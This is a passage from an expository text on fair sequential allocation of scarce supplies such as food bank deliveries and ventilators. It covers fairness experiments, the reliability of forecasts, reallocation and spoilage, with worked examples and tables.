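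Bortolotti, Kölle and colleagues (2025), in *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution*, used a similar design. They asked 719 people online to choose between a safe 100 tokens and a gamble that paid either 300 or nothing. Then 353 students in Cologne, who had no money at stake, decided how to divide the total earnings of pairs of these people. In one version, a computer decided the gambles at random. In another, a third person decided whether the gambler got 300 tokens or nothing, and could keep the money.

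The researchers grouped the students by how they usually divided the money.

| Type of spectator | When they equalize | Computer settles the gamble | Another person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | Never | 28% | 16% |
| Choice egalitarian | If both made the same choice | 37% | 18% |
| Insurer | If one of them ended up with nothing | 17% | 32% |
| Egalitarian | Always | 15% | 21% |

The remaining students fit no clear pattern. When two people took the same gamble and only one won, they had started with equal chances, so a spectator who judged by chances alone would leave the result as it was. Only the libertarians left it unchanged. The other three types, 69 percent of the students in the computer version, usually split the money evenly.

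These results probably understate how much people would object to unequal luck in a queue, since a gambler chooses to take a risk and someone at the second stop doesn't. The increase in insurers when another person settled the gamble may also be relevant, because the allocator's decision is partly why a latecomer gets only half a kilo. But the spectators could move money from the winner to the loser at no cost, while a food truck driver can't take back what people at the first stop have eaten. If the second crowd is small, the only way to equalize is to leave food on the truck, and Bortolotti and colleagues didn't ask anyone to accept that waste.

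Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, asked how much people care about chances when fairness costs them money. They paired 152 students at the University of Maryland. One student in each pair divided 100 tokens, worth $10, between the two of them, and the other had no say. The 76 deciders did this in several versions, and a random draw picked the one that counted. A given division produced the same expected amounts in all five versions below.

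| What the decider kept | What the other student received | Average tokens given | Gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Money | 21 | 50% |
| Money | A chance to win 100 tokens | 16 | 49% |
| Money | A chance to win 50 tokens | 15 | 39% |
| A chance at a single prize | The remaining chance at the same prize | 18 | 57% |
| A chance at a prize of their own | A separate chance at another prize | 16 | 54% |

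The fourth version is the closest to a lottery for a ventilator. One student wins everything and the other gets nothing, so a decider who compares only final results and even slightly prefers to win should keep every token. Yet 33 of the 76 gave some away, and 12 gave exactly half. If only chances mattered, the deciders should have given the same in every version, but they gave less when the other student received only a chance of winning. Brock and colleagues concluded that people probably care about both outcomes and chances.

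In a comment on the study by Brock and colleagues, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016) argued that the data are compatible with people caring only about chances. They pointed out that results didn't differ significantly between the most relevant versions, that the original analysis assumed people were indifferent to risk, and that the versions differed in how much they revealed about the decider's choice. Brock and colleagues had already noted that a lottery could hide the decider's choice, since the other student might win nothing in any case. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2016) published a reply. Both sides accept that chances matter to people even when the result can't be equal, and for rationing this agreement is more useful than the dispute.

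Andreoni and colleagues studied a situation closer to the allocator's, because their subjects divided a benefit between two strangers and the timing of the decision mattered. Their experiments had 702 participants. Each task involved two poor Kenyan families and 20 lottery tickets, one of which would win a family $10. A computer assigned ten of the tickets, often very unevenly, and the subject assigned the other ten. Most subjects evened out the totals, so if the computer had given all ten of its tickets to family A, they tended to give all ten of theirs to family B.

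Sometimes the subjects then learned that the winning ticket was one of the ten they had assigned, and could change their minds. The most common response was to divide those ten tickets evenly between the families. Each decision looks fair on its own, but together they give family A a 75 percent chance of winning, which is the 50 percent chance that one of the computer's tickets wins plus half of the remaining 50 percent. People who decided only after learning that the winning ticket was among their ten were 34 percentage points less likely to even out the original chances than people who decided before the draw, and 35 points more likely to divide the ten tickets evenly.

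A food truck driver could make the same switch. Suppose the plan is to give each person 1.4 kg at the first stop, then 2 kg at the second stop if it is quiet or 0.8 kg if it is busy, so that people at both stops average 1.4 kg. Only 20 people are waiting at the second stop. Giving them 2 kg now looks unfair to the people at the first stop, so the driver gives them 1.4 kg too and takes 36 kg back to the warehouse. If drivers always do this, people at the second stop get 1.4 kg on quiet days and 0.8 kg on busy ones, an average of only 1.1 kg, so they no longer have the equal chances that justified the plan.

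A food bank could prevent this by fixing the second stop's amounts before the truck leaves, but people may not want to bind themselves like that. About 40 percent of Andreoni and colleagues' subjects preferred to commit to their first decision, and about 30 percent preferred to stay free to change it. Those most inclined to switch were also more inclined to keep the option open. When subjects had to write down in advance what should happen if one of their own tickets won, many still asked for an even split. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most of them were applying a simple rule, to treat people equally from now on, without working out how it affected the overall chances, rather than changing their minds.

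## How far forecasts of later arrivals can be trusted

Giving people equal chances requires estimating how likely each crowd size is. In the running example, handing out 1.4 kg each at the first stop gives both stops an average fill rate of 0.7 if the large crowd comes half the time. If it comes three times out of four, the second stop averages only 0.55. Rules based on fairness of outcomes also depend on forecasts, though some require much more from a forecast than others.

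### What each rule needs to know

Projected proportional allocation needs only the average demand still to come, updated after each arrival. According to Manshadi and colleagues, the allocator doesn't need to know the order in which claimants will arrive. If the first state's outbreak turns out twice the expected size and the agency doesn't update its forecast for the other states, it will probably give the first state too much.

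Guarded-Hope also needs the error in its estimates of later arrivals to shrink as the end of the route nears. Sinclair and colleagues list several cases besides independent crowds where this is possible, including when each crowd depends only on the one before and when all crowds share an influence such as the weather. The easiest case is when the allocator knows the total in advance, for instance because people have signed up, and so needs no margin.

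A shared influence is hard to handle because the errors cancel out only once the allocator knows which influence is at work. Suppose that on the 100-stop route, with 250 units on the truck, every crowd is 20 percent larger than usual on half the trips and 20 percent smaller on the other half, so either about 300 or about 200 people come. A safe estimate has to allow for 300 plus the usual margin, which reduces the lower amount from 0.91 to 0.77 units. With $L = 0.1$, nobody can get more than 0.87 units, so the truck comes back with about 76 units on a quiet trip.

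After 20 stops, the allocator could tell a quiet trip from a busy one about 97 percent of the time, but it can't act on this because it has committed to giving everyone nearly equal amounts. Projected proportional allocation can act on it. On a busy trip, it starts by giving each person about one unit and later drops to about 0.8.

Neither rule protects later arrivals in a rare surge. If 80 people come to the truck's second stop only once in a hundred trips, Guarded-Hope's high estimate can miss them, as in the earlier example. Projected proportional allocation plans for the average of 20.6 people at the second stop and gives 1.98 kg each at the first, so on the day of the surge the latecomers get about half a kilo each. Its guarantee still holds because it applies to the average over all days.

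Records may also miss rare surges. If a surge has a one-in-a-hundred chance of occurring on any trip, a food bank with records of 100 trips has a 37 percent chance of having recorded none. Even good records of ordinary years would have been little help in forecasting New York State's need for intensive care beds in 2020. According to *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, that need peaked at 8,380 beds on 10 April. The state had started with an estimated 718 available.

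Both rules also assume that the allocator knows when the sequence ends. If the food bank's next shipment is a week late, an allocator who planned to use up the stock by the scheduled delivery date has little or nothing left for the extra week's stops.

### Testing the rules on wrong forecasts

Manshadi and colleagues reran their simulated epidemic with forecasts from two badly calibrated models. One was wrong about how contact rates drift over time, which made its demand forecasts about 25 percent too high. The other assumed that people stay infectious for 8 days instead of 10, which made its forecasts about 25 percent too low. (The paper gives two ranges for the drift that differ by a factor of ten, so the size of the first model's mistake is unclear, but its effect on the forecasts is clear.) The table gives the expected minimum fill rate.

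| Rule | Accurate model | Forecasts 25% too high | Forecasts 25% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected proportional allocation | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 |
| Dynamic programming | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.744 |
| Best fixed target | 0.544 | 0.469 | 0.544 |

Projected proportional allocation hardly changed when the forecasts were wrong. Dynamic programming lost 5 percent when the forecasts were too low, because it gave too much away early and in some simulations left a location with almost nothing. The fixed target did worst when the forecasts were too high. Because the forecasts implied a shortage, the allocator cut the target from 100 percent to 49 percent, and 22 percent of the supply went to waste.

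The rule's steadiness probably comes partly from how the researchers made its forecasts. They used similar simulated epidemics, and even in a badly calibrated model, a large first outbreak is usually followed by large later ones. An allocator whose forecast stays wrong at every step would do worse. Suppose an agency has 800 ventilators and four states will each need 300, so the fair fill rate is two-thirds.

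| Forecast of later need | 1st state | 2nd state | 3rd state | 4th state | Lowest fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.67 |
| Always 25% too high | 168 | 180 | 201 | 251 | 0.56 |
| Always 25% too low | 246 | 222 | 190 | 142 | 0.47 |

A forecast that is too high leaves the first state with too little. A forecast that is too low does more damage, because each state that gets too much leaves less for a shrinking number of others, and the last state ends up short.

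Liang and Lyu (2022), in *From Efficiency to Fairness*, simulated a food truck that visits 12 agencies with enough food for 60 percent of average demand. The only forecast their rule uses is the average demand at the agencies still to come. It tracks how far each agency has fallen short of a target fill rate on past trips and favours those furthest behind. When demand varied by 10 percent around its average, each agency's average fill rate was almost the same as under a plan made with hindsight. At 50 percent, the gap was slightly wider and the rule wasted more food, though no more than about 4 percent. Shuffling the order of visits 1,000 times made almost no difference.

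These results show that a rule based on averages works well when demand is hard to predict, but not how well it works when the forecast is wrong, because Liang and Lyu gave it the true averages. Their comparison also puts the fixed target at a disadvantage, because they set it to the highest average fill rate they thought any rule could reach. That rate was above 0.6, so the truck would often run out before the last stops. At 10 percent variation, with a target of 0.57, the supply would have lasted the whole route on about 95 percent of trips.

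### What rough knowledge is worth

An allocator who distrusts averages may still be sure of a range. Suppose at least $m$ and at most $N$ people will come to share a supply $B$, and the allocator promises everyone a fraction $c$ of the hindsight fair share. If only $m$ people come, that share is $B/m$, so each of the first $m$ people must get at least $cB/m$. After that, any arrival could be the last, so the $k$-th person must get at least $cB/k$. The first $m$ people therefore take $cB$ between them, and the total fits within the supply if

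$$c \le \frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{m+1}+\frac{1}{m+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{N}}.$$

Giving everyone exactly these amounts reaches the limit. With $m = 1$, this is the harmonic rule. The next table compares the result for $N = 100$ with the simpler policy of giving everyone 1 percent of the supply.

| Fewest people who could come | Guaranteed fraction, best schedule | Guaranteed fraction, 1% each |
|---|---|---|
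| 1 | 19% | 1% |
| 10 | 31% | 10% |
| 50 | 59% | 50% |
| 80 | 82% | 80% |
| 90 | 91% | 90% |

Knowing that at least 50 people will come triples the fraction of the fair share that an allocator can guarantee. When the forecast range is narrow, the best schedule guarantees only slightly more than equal amounts do, so an allocator might as well give everyone the same amount. On the 100-stop route, where about 95 percent of trips have between 226 and 274 people, the best schedule guarantees 84 percent of the fair share and equal amounts guarantee 82 percent.

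Setting a forecast's lower limit too high does less harm than setting its upper limit too low. If the allocator plans for 50 to 100 people and only 25 come, each still gets 30 percent of the fair share. If 110 come, the last ten get nothing.

Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar (2022), in *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty*, reached almost the same schedule for a different aim, which is to maximize total reward, as an advertiser with a fixed budget does. Their allocator knows only that the number of requests lies between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. It spends at a constant rate for the first $\tau_1$ requests and then at a rate proportional to $1/t$. For long enough sequences, this guarantees at least $1/(1+\ln(\tau_2/\tau_1))$ of the reward possible with hindsight. Under any rule, the guaranteed fraction falls towards zero as $\tau_2/\tau_1$ grows.

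They also show that planning for a single end date leaves supply unused if it assumes too many requests and exhausts supply early if it assumes too few. If the latest possible end is ten times the earliest, no single guess can guarantee more than 32 percent of the best reward, while the best schedule they compute reaches about 54 percent. An allocator who must give each person a fraction of the fair share can promise only about 30 percent over the same range. Later gains can offset a poor start in the total reward, but they don't help a person who already got too little.

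Balseiro and colleagues add a prediction of the end date that may be wrong. The allocator chooses what fraction of the best result possible in hindsight to guarantee whatever the end date, then picks the spending schedule that keeps this guarantee and does best if the prediction is right. The same method works for fair shares. Suppose 50 to 100 people may come and the forecast is 60. To guarantee a fraction $c$ of an equal share of the budget $B$, the allocator reserves $cB/k$ for the $k$-th person, for each $k$ from 61 to 100, and divides the rest equally among the first 60.

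| Fraction promised for any number from 50 to 100 | Fraction everyone gets if 60 come |
|---|---|
| 59.2% (forecast ignored) | 59.2% |
| 58.5% | 70% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 87% |
| 0 (forecast trusted completely) | 100% |

Without the forecast, the first 50 people already get 71 percent of what their share would be if 60 came, and only the next ten get less. The first step, raising those ten to nearly the same level, takes about 1 percent of the supply. Each further gain takes much more, so an allocator with a doubtful forecast can stop after the first step.

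Computer scientists call rules of this kind learning-augmented, and much of the 2026 work on them in fair division concerns goods that arrive over time for a fixed group of people. In *Online Fair Division with Budget Constraints* (2026), the allocator uses a forecast of the goods to reserve a quota of each type for each recipient. If the forecast is perfect, the allocation matches the plan, and the loss of fairness grows with the forecast's error. *Learning-Augmented Online Allocation under Unreliable Advice* (2026) combines predictions with a cautious fallback and a correction for recipients who have fallen behind. It was tested on film ratings, a setting quite different from a food queue, with advice that was noisy, adversarial or out of date.

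Work on allocating to people who arrive over time still tends to take the forecast as given. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) allows for claimants who might lie about their needs, but assumes that the planner knows the distribution of each claimant's demand and that demands are independent.

An accurate forecast can also leave out what the allocator needs. *Online Allocation with Unknown Shared Supply* (2026) gives a case where the allocator knows total demand and total supply, but later demand is equally likely to come from a nearby site or a distant one. Since the totals are the same either way, they don't help the allocator decide how much to send to a third site now. When there is only one good, everyone has an equal claim and there are no transport costs, a forecast of the total number of people is enough.

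### How forecasts did in 2020

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published one of the most prominent early COVID-19 forecasts on 26 March 2020. Its first version projected that need would exceed hospital capacity even with social distancing, according to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*. The model calculated each US state's need for beds and ventilators from projected deaths, so errors in the death projections led to errors in the projected need.

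*Learning as We Go* (2020) compares IHME's projected COVID-19 deaths with the actual ones. Daily deaths should fall outside a 95 percent interval about one time in twenty, but for the first IHME model they did so in 51 to 76 percent of states. A major revision in early May narrowed the intervals, which then captured the actual figure less often. Guarded-Hope uses intervals like these to set how much to hold back, so an agency using it with this model would often have held back the wrong amount.

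In Britain, early estimates put the need at 30,000 ventilators on top of the existing 8,000 or so, and planners later cut the 30,000 to 18,000. According to *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England*, the accuracy of these estimates is hard to check because they left out the effect of lockdown. British models that included it were very accurate nationally. But some hospitals filled up while many beds elsewhere stood empty, so an agency that ships equipment needs local figures.

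*Navigating hospitals safely through the COVID-19 epidemic tide* describes how a university hospital forecast its needs before its first wave, using data from epidemics elsewhere and expert opinion. The hospital expected a peak of 116 patients on general wards, but the actual peak was 66. It expected intensive care to peak at 47 patients on 19 April, but the peak was 34 on 8 April. A second model, fitted to the hospital's own patients, became more accurate as data came in, but the hospital could run it daily only after 5 April, three days before the intensive care peak.

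Forecasts over shorter periods did better. *A Predictive Model for Patient Census and Ventilator Requirements at Individual Hospitals* describes predictions one, three and seven days ahead that matched actual ventilator use reasonably well, though they were too low while admissions were rising and too high just after admissions levelled off. In Italy, forecasts made one to two weeks after lockdown began correctly predicted the national peak in intensive care admissions, according to *Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19*.

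Forecast errors remained large even after modelers had more experience. *Assessing the reliability of medical resource demand models* (Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan, 2024) scored eight models on the COVID-19 wave of late 2020 and early 2021 in eight US states. Typical errors in the size of the peak were around 50 percent, and forecasts were too low more often than too high.

That is twice the error Manshadi and colleagues tested, and it is more often an underestimate, which hurts late claimants. If the agency with 800 ventilators always underestimates later need by half, projected proportional allocation gives the four states 300, 250, 167 and 83. The first decision is the most exposed to forecast error. In the simulated epidemic the four peaks came about three weeks apart, so the agency had to judge the last state's need some nine weeks ahead. Even forecasts for the next week tended to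 run low as a wave was rising.

### Changing earlier allocations

An allocator who can revise earlier decisions depends much less on a forecast. The simplest revision is to give earlier recipients more. In the running example, suppose the truck gives 1 kg each at the first stop and can reach those people again. If 80 people come to the second stop, they also get 1 kg each. If 20 come, they get 2 kg each, and the remaining 40 kg provides another 1 kg for each of the first 40 people. Everyone gets the hindsight fair share in both cases, though in the second case the first 40 people have to wait for half of theirs.

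Kash, Procaccia and Shah (2014), in *No Agent Left Behind*, study this kind of revision for computing systems. People arrive one by one and stay, and each needs several resources in fixed proportions, such as two processors for every gigabyte of memory. The allocator knows that $n$ people will arrive in total. It may add to earlier shares but never reduce them, and when $k$ people have arrived it may use up to $k/n$ of each resource. Under one of their rules, everyone is, from arrival onward, at least as well off as they would be with $1/n$ of each resource. One person can envy another only if the other arrived earlier and has received nothing more since the envious person arrived. Nobody gains by misstating their needs. The allocator must still know $n$ to apply the rule, so overestimating the number of arrivals leaves resources idle.

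Taking back is more powerful. Friedman, Psomas and Vardi (2015), in *Dynamic Fair Division with Minimal Disruptions*, let the allocator reduce the shares of at most $d$ people each time someone arrives. When $d = 1$, the allocator can give $k$ people the fractions

$$\log_2\frac{k+1}{k},\quad \log_2\frac{k+2}{k+1},\quad \dots,\quad \log_2\frac{2k}{2k-1},$$

which always add up to 1. When the next person arrives, the allocator splits the largest share into two, and the result is the same list for $k+1$ people. Here is how it works with 120 processors.

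| People present | Shares | Equal share | Smallest as a fraction of the equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| 2 | 70.2, 49.8 | 60 | 83% |
| 3 | 49.8, 38.6, 31.6 | 40 | 79% |
| 4 | 38.6, 31.6, 26.7, 23.1 | 30 | 77% |

However many people come, nobody ever has less than 72 percent of an equal share, and no processor is idle. The allocator needs no forecast, not even an upper limit on arrivals. If it can never take anything back, the most it can promise is 19 percent with a limit of 100 people, and nothing without a limit. In general, the guarantee for a very long sequence is

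$$\frac{1}{(d+1)\ln(1+1/d)},$$

or 82 percent if the allocator may disturb two people at each arrival and 95 percent if it may disturb ten. In *Controlled Dynamic Fair Division* (2017), the same three researchers allow less than one disturbance per arrival. The guarantee then falls only with the logarithm of the longest run of arrivals during which the allocator can't take anything back.

A computing cluster can revise its allocations because a scheduler can reclaim processors or memory, though this slows or interrupts someone's job. An agency can also move an idle ventilator to another state, or a health service can move patients to a region with free beds. Taking a ventilator from a patient who is using it is very different, and food can't be recovered once people have eaten it. Even where revision is possible, the recipients may not accept a loss. *Online Fair Division with Upgrade Recourse*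 (2026) describes a team that gets fewer early choices because it is forecast to receive valuable devices later. If the devices never come, the allocator may be unable to compensate that team without making another worse off.

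## What unused supply costs

An allocator that can't go back to people it has already served has to use any unneeded reserve elsewhere. The measure of waste used so far counts that reserve as lost. This is right for an empty airline seat, but a food bank can often put leftover tins on the next truck.

In the running example, an allocator who gives 1 kg each at the first stop and up to 2 kg each at the second brings home 40 kg when only 20 people come, and 20 kg on average. If the food bank throws the leftovers away, it wastes a sixth of the load on average. If it sends them out on the next trip and 3 percent spoils before then, it loses an average of 0.6 kg.

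This changes how much an allocator should hold back. Littlewood's rule, as airlines use it, gives an unsold seat no value after take-off. Suppose instead that an unneeded unit keeps a value $s$, while giving it out now is worth $v$ and meeting a stronger claim later is worth $w$. Holding it back is then worthwhile if the chance of the later claim exceeds

$$\frac{v-s}{w-s}.$$

Holding back rice can make sense when holding back fresh bread does not, because leftover rice keeps more of its value. If the later claim is worth 20 percent more than the present one, and an unneeded unit becomes worthless, holding the unit back is worthwhile only when the chance that the later claim arrives exceeds 83 percent. That threshold falls to 33 percent if an unneeded unit keeps 90 percent of its present value, and to 13 percent if it keeps 97 percent.

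### When food spoils before people arrive

*Online Fair Allocation of Perishable Resources* (Banerjee, Hssaine and Sinclair, 2024) extends the fixed-supply model behind Guarded-Hope to goods whose units each spoil at a random time. The allocator knows the distribution of these times and, before the route begins, fixes the order for handing out the goods, for instance by the date on the packet. Counterfactual envy still compares each person's amount with $B/N$, as if nothing had spoiled.

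Everyone can get $B/N$ only if spoilage lags behind arrivals. Let $P_{<t}$ be the amount that spoils before round $t$ and $N_{<t}$ the number of people who come before it. The condition is

$$\frac{P_{<t}}{B}\ \le\ \frac{N_{<t}}{N}\qquad\text{for every round } t\ge 2.$$

Banerjee and colleagues call such a supply offset-expiring. They prove that handing out the goods in the order they spoil can give everyone $B/N$ if and only if the condition holds.

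Suppose 60 kg of the truck's 120 kg is fresh produce that spoils after the first stop. If 20 people come to the second stop, two-thirds of all the people come before the produce spoils. Only half the food is produce, so the condition holds. The 40 people at the first stop take all the produce and 20 kg of dry food, and everyone at both stops gets 2 kg. If 80 people come to the second stop, only a third of the people come before the produce spoils, so the condition fails. The fair share is 1 kg, but only the 60 kg of dry food can reach the second stop, which is 0.75 kg each.

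| First stop gets | Produce that spoils | Second stop gets, if 80 come | Hindsight envy | Counterfactual envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 kg | 30 kg | 0.75 kg | 0 | 0.25 kg |
| 1 kg | 20 kg | 0.75 kg | 0.25 kg | 0.25 kg |
| 1.5 kg | 0 | 0.75 kg | 0.75 kg | 0.5 kg |

Hindsight envy and counterfactual envy now conflict. An allocator aiming for the fair share gives the first stop 1 kg, which leaves a gap between stops. One aiming for equality gives everybody 0.75 kg, so nobody gets the fair share. When goods keep, treating people alike and wasting little must bring everyone near the fair share. With the produce, equal treatment itself causes waste, because more spoils when the first stop takes less.

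In the last row of the table, people at the second stop get 0.75 kg whatever the allocator does, because the produce can't reach them. Holding it back protects nobody, so the levelling-down objection applies in full.

Banerjee and colleagues also use their condition to advise food banks on donations. Some food banks refuse all perishable food, which they consider too severe. They suggest refusing only food that will spoil faster than the food bank can hand it out. But if the food bank refused 30 kg of the produce, the truck would carry 90 kg, everyone would get 0.75 kg when 80 people come, and waste and both kinds of envy would be zero. Nobody would eat more than in the first row of the table, and people at the first stop would eat half as much as in the last row. The scores improve only because $B$ is smaller. The work of getting rid of spoiled food is a better reason to refuse a donation.

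### How much spoilage lowers the safe amount

With perishable goods, the lower amount $\underline{X}$, which the allocator can safely promise everyone, is the largest $X$ that satisfies

$$X\ \le\ \frac{B-\overline{\Delta}(X)}{\overline{N}},$$

where $\overline{N}$ is a high estimate of the number of people and $\overline{\Delta}(X)$ is a high estimate of what spoils if everyone gets $X$. The amount appears on both sides because food spoils faster than it goes out only when the allocator is slow.

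To estimate spoilage, Banerjee and colleagues assume the slowest plausible route, with small crowds. They find the latest round in which each unit would be handed out, then add up the probabilities that each unit spoils before its round. On the truck, the first stop uses $40X$ kg of the 60 kg of produce, so $60-40X$ kg spoils. With 120 people as the high estimate, this gives $\underline{X}=0.75$ kg.

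The spoilage loss, written $\ell$ here, is how far this falls short of the amount the allocator could promise if nothing spoiled:

$$\ell=\frac{B}{\overline{N}}-\underline{X}.$$

The loss on the truck is 0.25 kg per person, or 30 kg in total, but it can be much larger. In one simulation with 150 rounds, where each unit had about a 1-in-150 chance of spoiling in each round, the safe amount fell from 0.89 to about 0.4 units.

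Banerjee and colleagues call the loss unavoidable and prove that in some cases no rule can do better. In their example, there are $T$ units and $T$ rounds, and in each round one person comes and one unit spoils. The allocator has committed to giving out the longest-lasting unit first. Only that unit is still good in the last round, so to keep something for the last person, the allocator can give out no more than one unit in total. With 100 rounds, 99 units spoil.

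The loss in this example comes entirely from giving out the goods in a bad order. Giving them out in the order they spoil would provide each person with one unit and waste nothing. The truck's 30 kg is also avoidable if the allocator accepts a gap of 0.75 kg. So the theorem limits what an allocator can guarantee with any order and any pattern of spoilage, but it doesn't imply that a particular food bank must lose this much.

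### Three regimes

If goods don't spoil, waste falls in proportion to $1/L$ as the permitted gap $L$ grows, once $L$ is above $1/\sqrt{T}$. Banerjee and colleagues find that spoilage can remove this benefit.

| Permitted gap $L$ | Spoilage loss per person $\ell$ | Order of waste |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Any | $\sqrt{T}+T\ell$ |
| Above $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Above $1/\sqrt{T}$ | $T\ell$ |
| Above $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Below $1/\sqrt{T}$ | The larger of $1/L$ and $T\ell$ |

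On a route of 10,000 stops, $1/\sqrt{T}$ is 0.01. Ignoring constants, widening the gap between amounts saves nothing while the gap is below 0.01. If spoilage wastes 0.02 units per person, about 200 units go to waste however unequal the amounts are. If it wastes 0.0005 units per person, widening the gap from 0.01 to 0.2 cuts waste from about 100 units to 5. Spoilage alone accounts for those 5 units, so a still wider gap adds envy without saving anything more.

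### A rule with a spoilage forecast

The rule that achieves these results is Guarded-Hope with the new lower amount and one more term in its test. The allocator gives the upper amount, $\overline{X}=\underline{X}+L$, when

$$B_t\ \ge\ N_t\,\overline{X}+\underline{X}\,\overline{N}_{>t}+\overline{P}_t,$$

where $\overline{N}_{>t}$ is a high estimate of later arrivals. The new term, $\overline{P}_t$, is a high estimate of what will still spoil.

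Lowering the promised amount can lead the allocator to hand out more. Suppose an allocator has 90 units, one person is present and at most 100 more will come. Under Guarded-Hope, with a lower amount of 0.89 and a gap of 0.2, the allocator must keep 89 units. Giving the person the upper amount of 1.09 would bring the total to 90.09, so the person gets 0.89. If the allocator instead allows for spoilage by reducing the lower amount to 0.75 and setting aside 10 units for food that will go bad, it needs to keep only 85 units, so the person gets the upper amount of 0.95.

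A large standard portion commits the allocator to a large reserve, and the food in the reserve is what spoils. If the allocator keeps to the large portion anyway, it may run out before the last people arrive. Banerjee and colleagues therefore reject the idea that perishable goods call for a large standard portion from the start. Handing out more at every stop leaves less to spoil, but promising a larger portion doesn't always do so.

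The spoilage forecast can itself cause waste, because it doesn't fall when the allocator gives out more now. On the truck, the allocator expects 30 kg of produce to spoil and must keep 60 kg for the 80 people who may come. That leaves 30 kg for the first stop, or 0.75 kg each. The test rules out any larger amount, even though the extra food would come from the 30 kg that is about to spoil, so that 30 kg rots. Banerjee and colleagues need a forecast that doesn't depend on the allocator's decisions in order to prove their guarantee.

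### Simulated spoilage and a year of ginger

Banerjee and colleagues tested the rule on simulated supplies in which each unit had the same chance of spoiling in every round. They compared it with Guarded-Hope, which ignores spoilage, and set the permitted gap to $T^{-0.35}$ for both. The table shows how often each rule ran out of supply before the end of a 150-round sequence.

| Chance that a unit spoils in a round | Guarded-Hope ran out | Rule with a spoilage forecast ran out |
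|---|---|---|
| 0.40% | 100% | 11% |
| 0.25% | 68% | 3% |
| 0.19% | 22% | 0% |
| 0.15% | 6% | 0% |

At a spoilage rate of 0.40 percent a round, a unit that nobody takes has a 45 percent chance of spoiling within 150 rounds.

In runs with 100 rounds, widening the gap barely reduced Guarded-Hope's waste at the two highest spoilage rates. At every rate, the new rule cut waste sharply in return for a little envy. The best balance between waste and envy came at a gap of about $T^{-0.35}$, or 0.2 units for 100 rounds, compared with 0.1 when nothing spoils. At the lowest rate, Guarded-Hope came closer to the hindsight fair share, while the new rule had slightly less waste and hindsight envy.

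The group then used a large Chinese supermarket chain's records of daily ginger demand and spoilage rates. The simulated allocator had 1,168 units to last 365 days.

| Rule | Hindsight envy | Counterfactual envy | Units that reached nobody | Ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount, ignoring spoilage | 1.03 | 1.18 | 445 | 100% |
| Fixed amount, allowing for spoilage | 0 | 0.60 | 606 | 0% |
| Guarded-Hope | 1.44 | 1.17 | 344 | 100% |
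| Rule with a spoilage forecast | 0.42 | 0.78 | 373 | 39% |

Guarded-Hope gave out 825 units, about 4 percent more than the new rule's 795, but hindsight envy was 71 percent lower under the new rule. The new rule also wasted less than the larger fixed amount. Banerjee and colleagues take this as evidence that generous portions needn't reduce waste. That comparison is shaky, because under the larger fixed amount 98 of the 445 units neither spoiled nor reached anyone, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that ran out of supply every time.

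Allowing inequality also reduced waste more than the theory suggests. Spoilage is heavy here, so according to the theorem a wider gap shouldn't change how fast waste grows with the length of the sequence. But the theorem ignores constant factors, and moving from the smaller fixed amount to two amounts cut waste by 38 percent, from 606 units to 373, which would matter a great deal to a food bank.

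The test is very different from how a shop or a food bank works. The simulated allocator receives a whole year's ginger on the first day, whereas the real shops restocked throughout the year. In the model, old ginger is also no more likely than fresh ginger to go bad the next day.

### Which goods to give out first

Packet dates are only a rough guide to spoilage, because food is often good for some time after them, and some food banks encourage people to donate food that is past its best-before date. Trying every possible order would take far too long, so Banerjee and colleagues compared three simple ones:

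- the earliest average spoilage date first;
- the least predictable goods first, judged by the standard deviation of the spoilage date divided by its average;
- the earliest cautious date first, where the cautious date is the average minus 1.96 standard deviations.

If bread lasts 25 days give or take 1 and salad lasts 25 days give or take 12, their average expiry dates are the same. The cautious date is day 23 for the bread and day 1.5 for the salad, so the salad should go first.

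The simulations covered 100 units over 50 rounds in two settings. In one, half the goods had the same average spoilage date, but some spoiled much less predictably than others. In the other, half the goods spoiled one after another on known dates. The other half lasted to the end in both settings. The table shows how many of the 100 units reached nobody.

| Order | Same average date, some less predictable | Known dates |
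|---|---|---|
| Earliest average date | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Least predictable | 1.8 | 48.7 |
| Earliest cautious date | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Only the cautious date did well in both settings. Going by unpredictability alone failed badly when dates were known, because the allocator gave out long-lasting goods first while the others spoiled. Two invented settings are weak evidence, but the advice is sensible and easy to explain to staff. An allocator can also treat every date as a few days earlier, so that a family has time to drink the milk it takes home.

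### A store that keeps filling

When a food bank keeps receiving donations, an unneeded reserve normally stays on the shelf for the next visitors and causes waste only when there is no room for new donations. In Onyeze and colleagues' model, the food bank can store at most $M$ units. In each round, a random donation arrives, then a random number of people, and the food bank chooses how much to give each person. It throws away whatever doesn't fit and buys any shortfall from outside. Inefficiency is the average combined cost of the two per round.

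The only fixed amount per person that a food bank can sustain in the long run is the average donation divided by the average number of people. A food bank that receives 5,000 kg a week on average and has 2,500 visitors can give each of them 2 kg. If it always gave 2.1 kg, its store would empty and it would have to buy about 250 kg a week indefinitely. Even giving 2 kg is somewhat inefficient, because chance will sometimes fill or empty the store. Onyeze and colleagues prove that the inefficiency of perfectly equal amounts is of order $1/M$.

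Suppose a store's stock is a whole number of units from 0 to $M$. In each round it rises by one with probability $p$, falls by one with probability $p$ and otherwise stays the same, except that it can't go below 0 or above $M$. In the long run, the stock moves from any level to the next as often as it moves back. Since both moves have probability $p$, the stock spends equal time at each of the $M+1$ levels. The store is therefore full or empty a fraction $2/(M+1)$ of the time, which is when a donation can overflow or a visitor can find too little.

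Now the allocator gives slightly less when the store is under half full and slightly more when it is over. Suppose this moves the stock towards the middle by $d$ units a round on average. Below the middle, the stock then rises with probability $p+d/2$ and falls with probability $p-d/2$, and above the middle the two probabilities change places. Each level becomes

$$\rho=\frac{2p+d}{2p-d}$$

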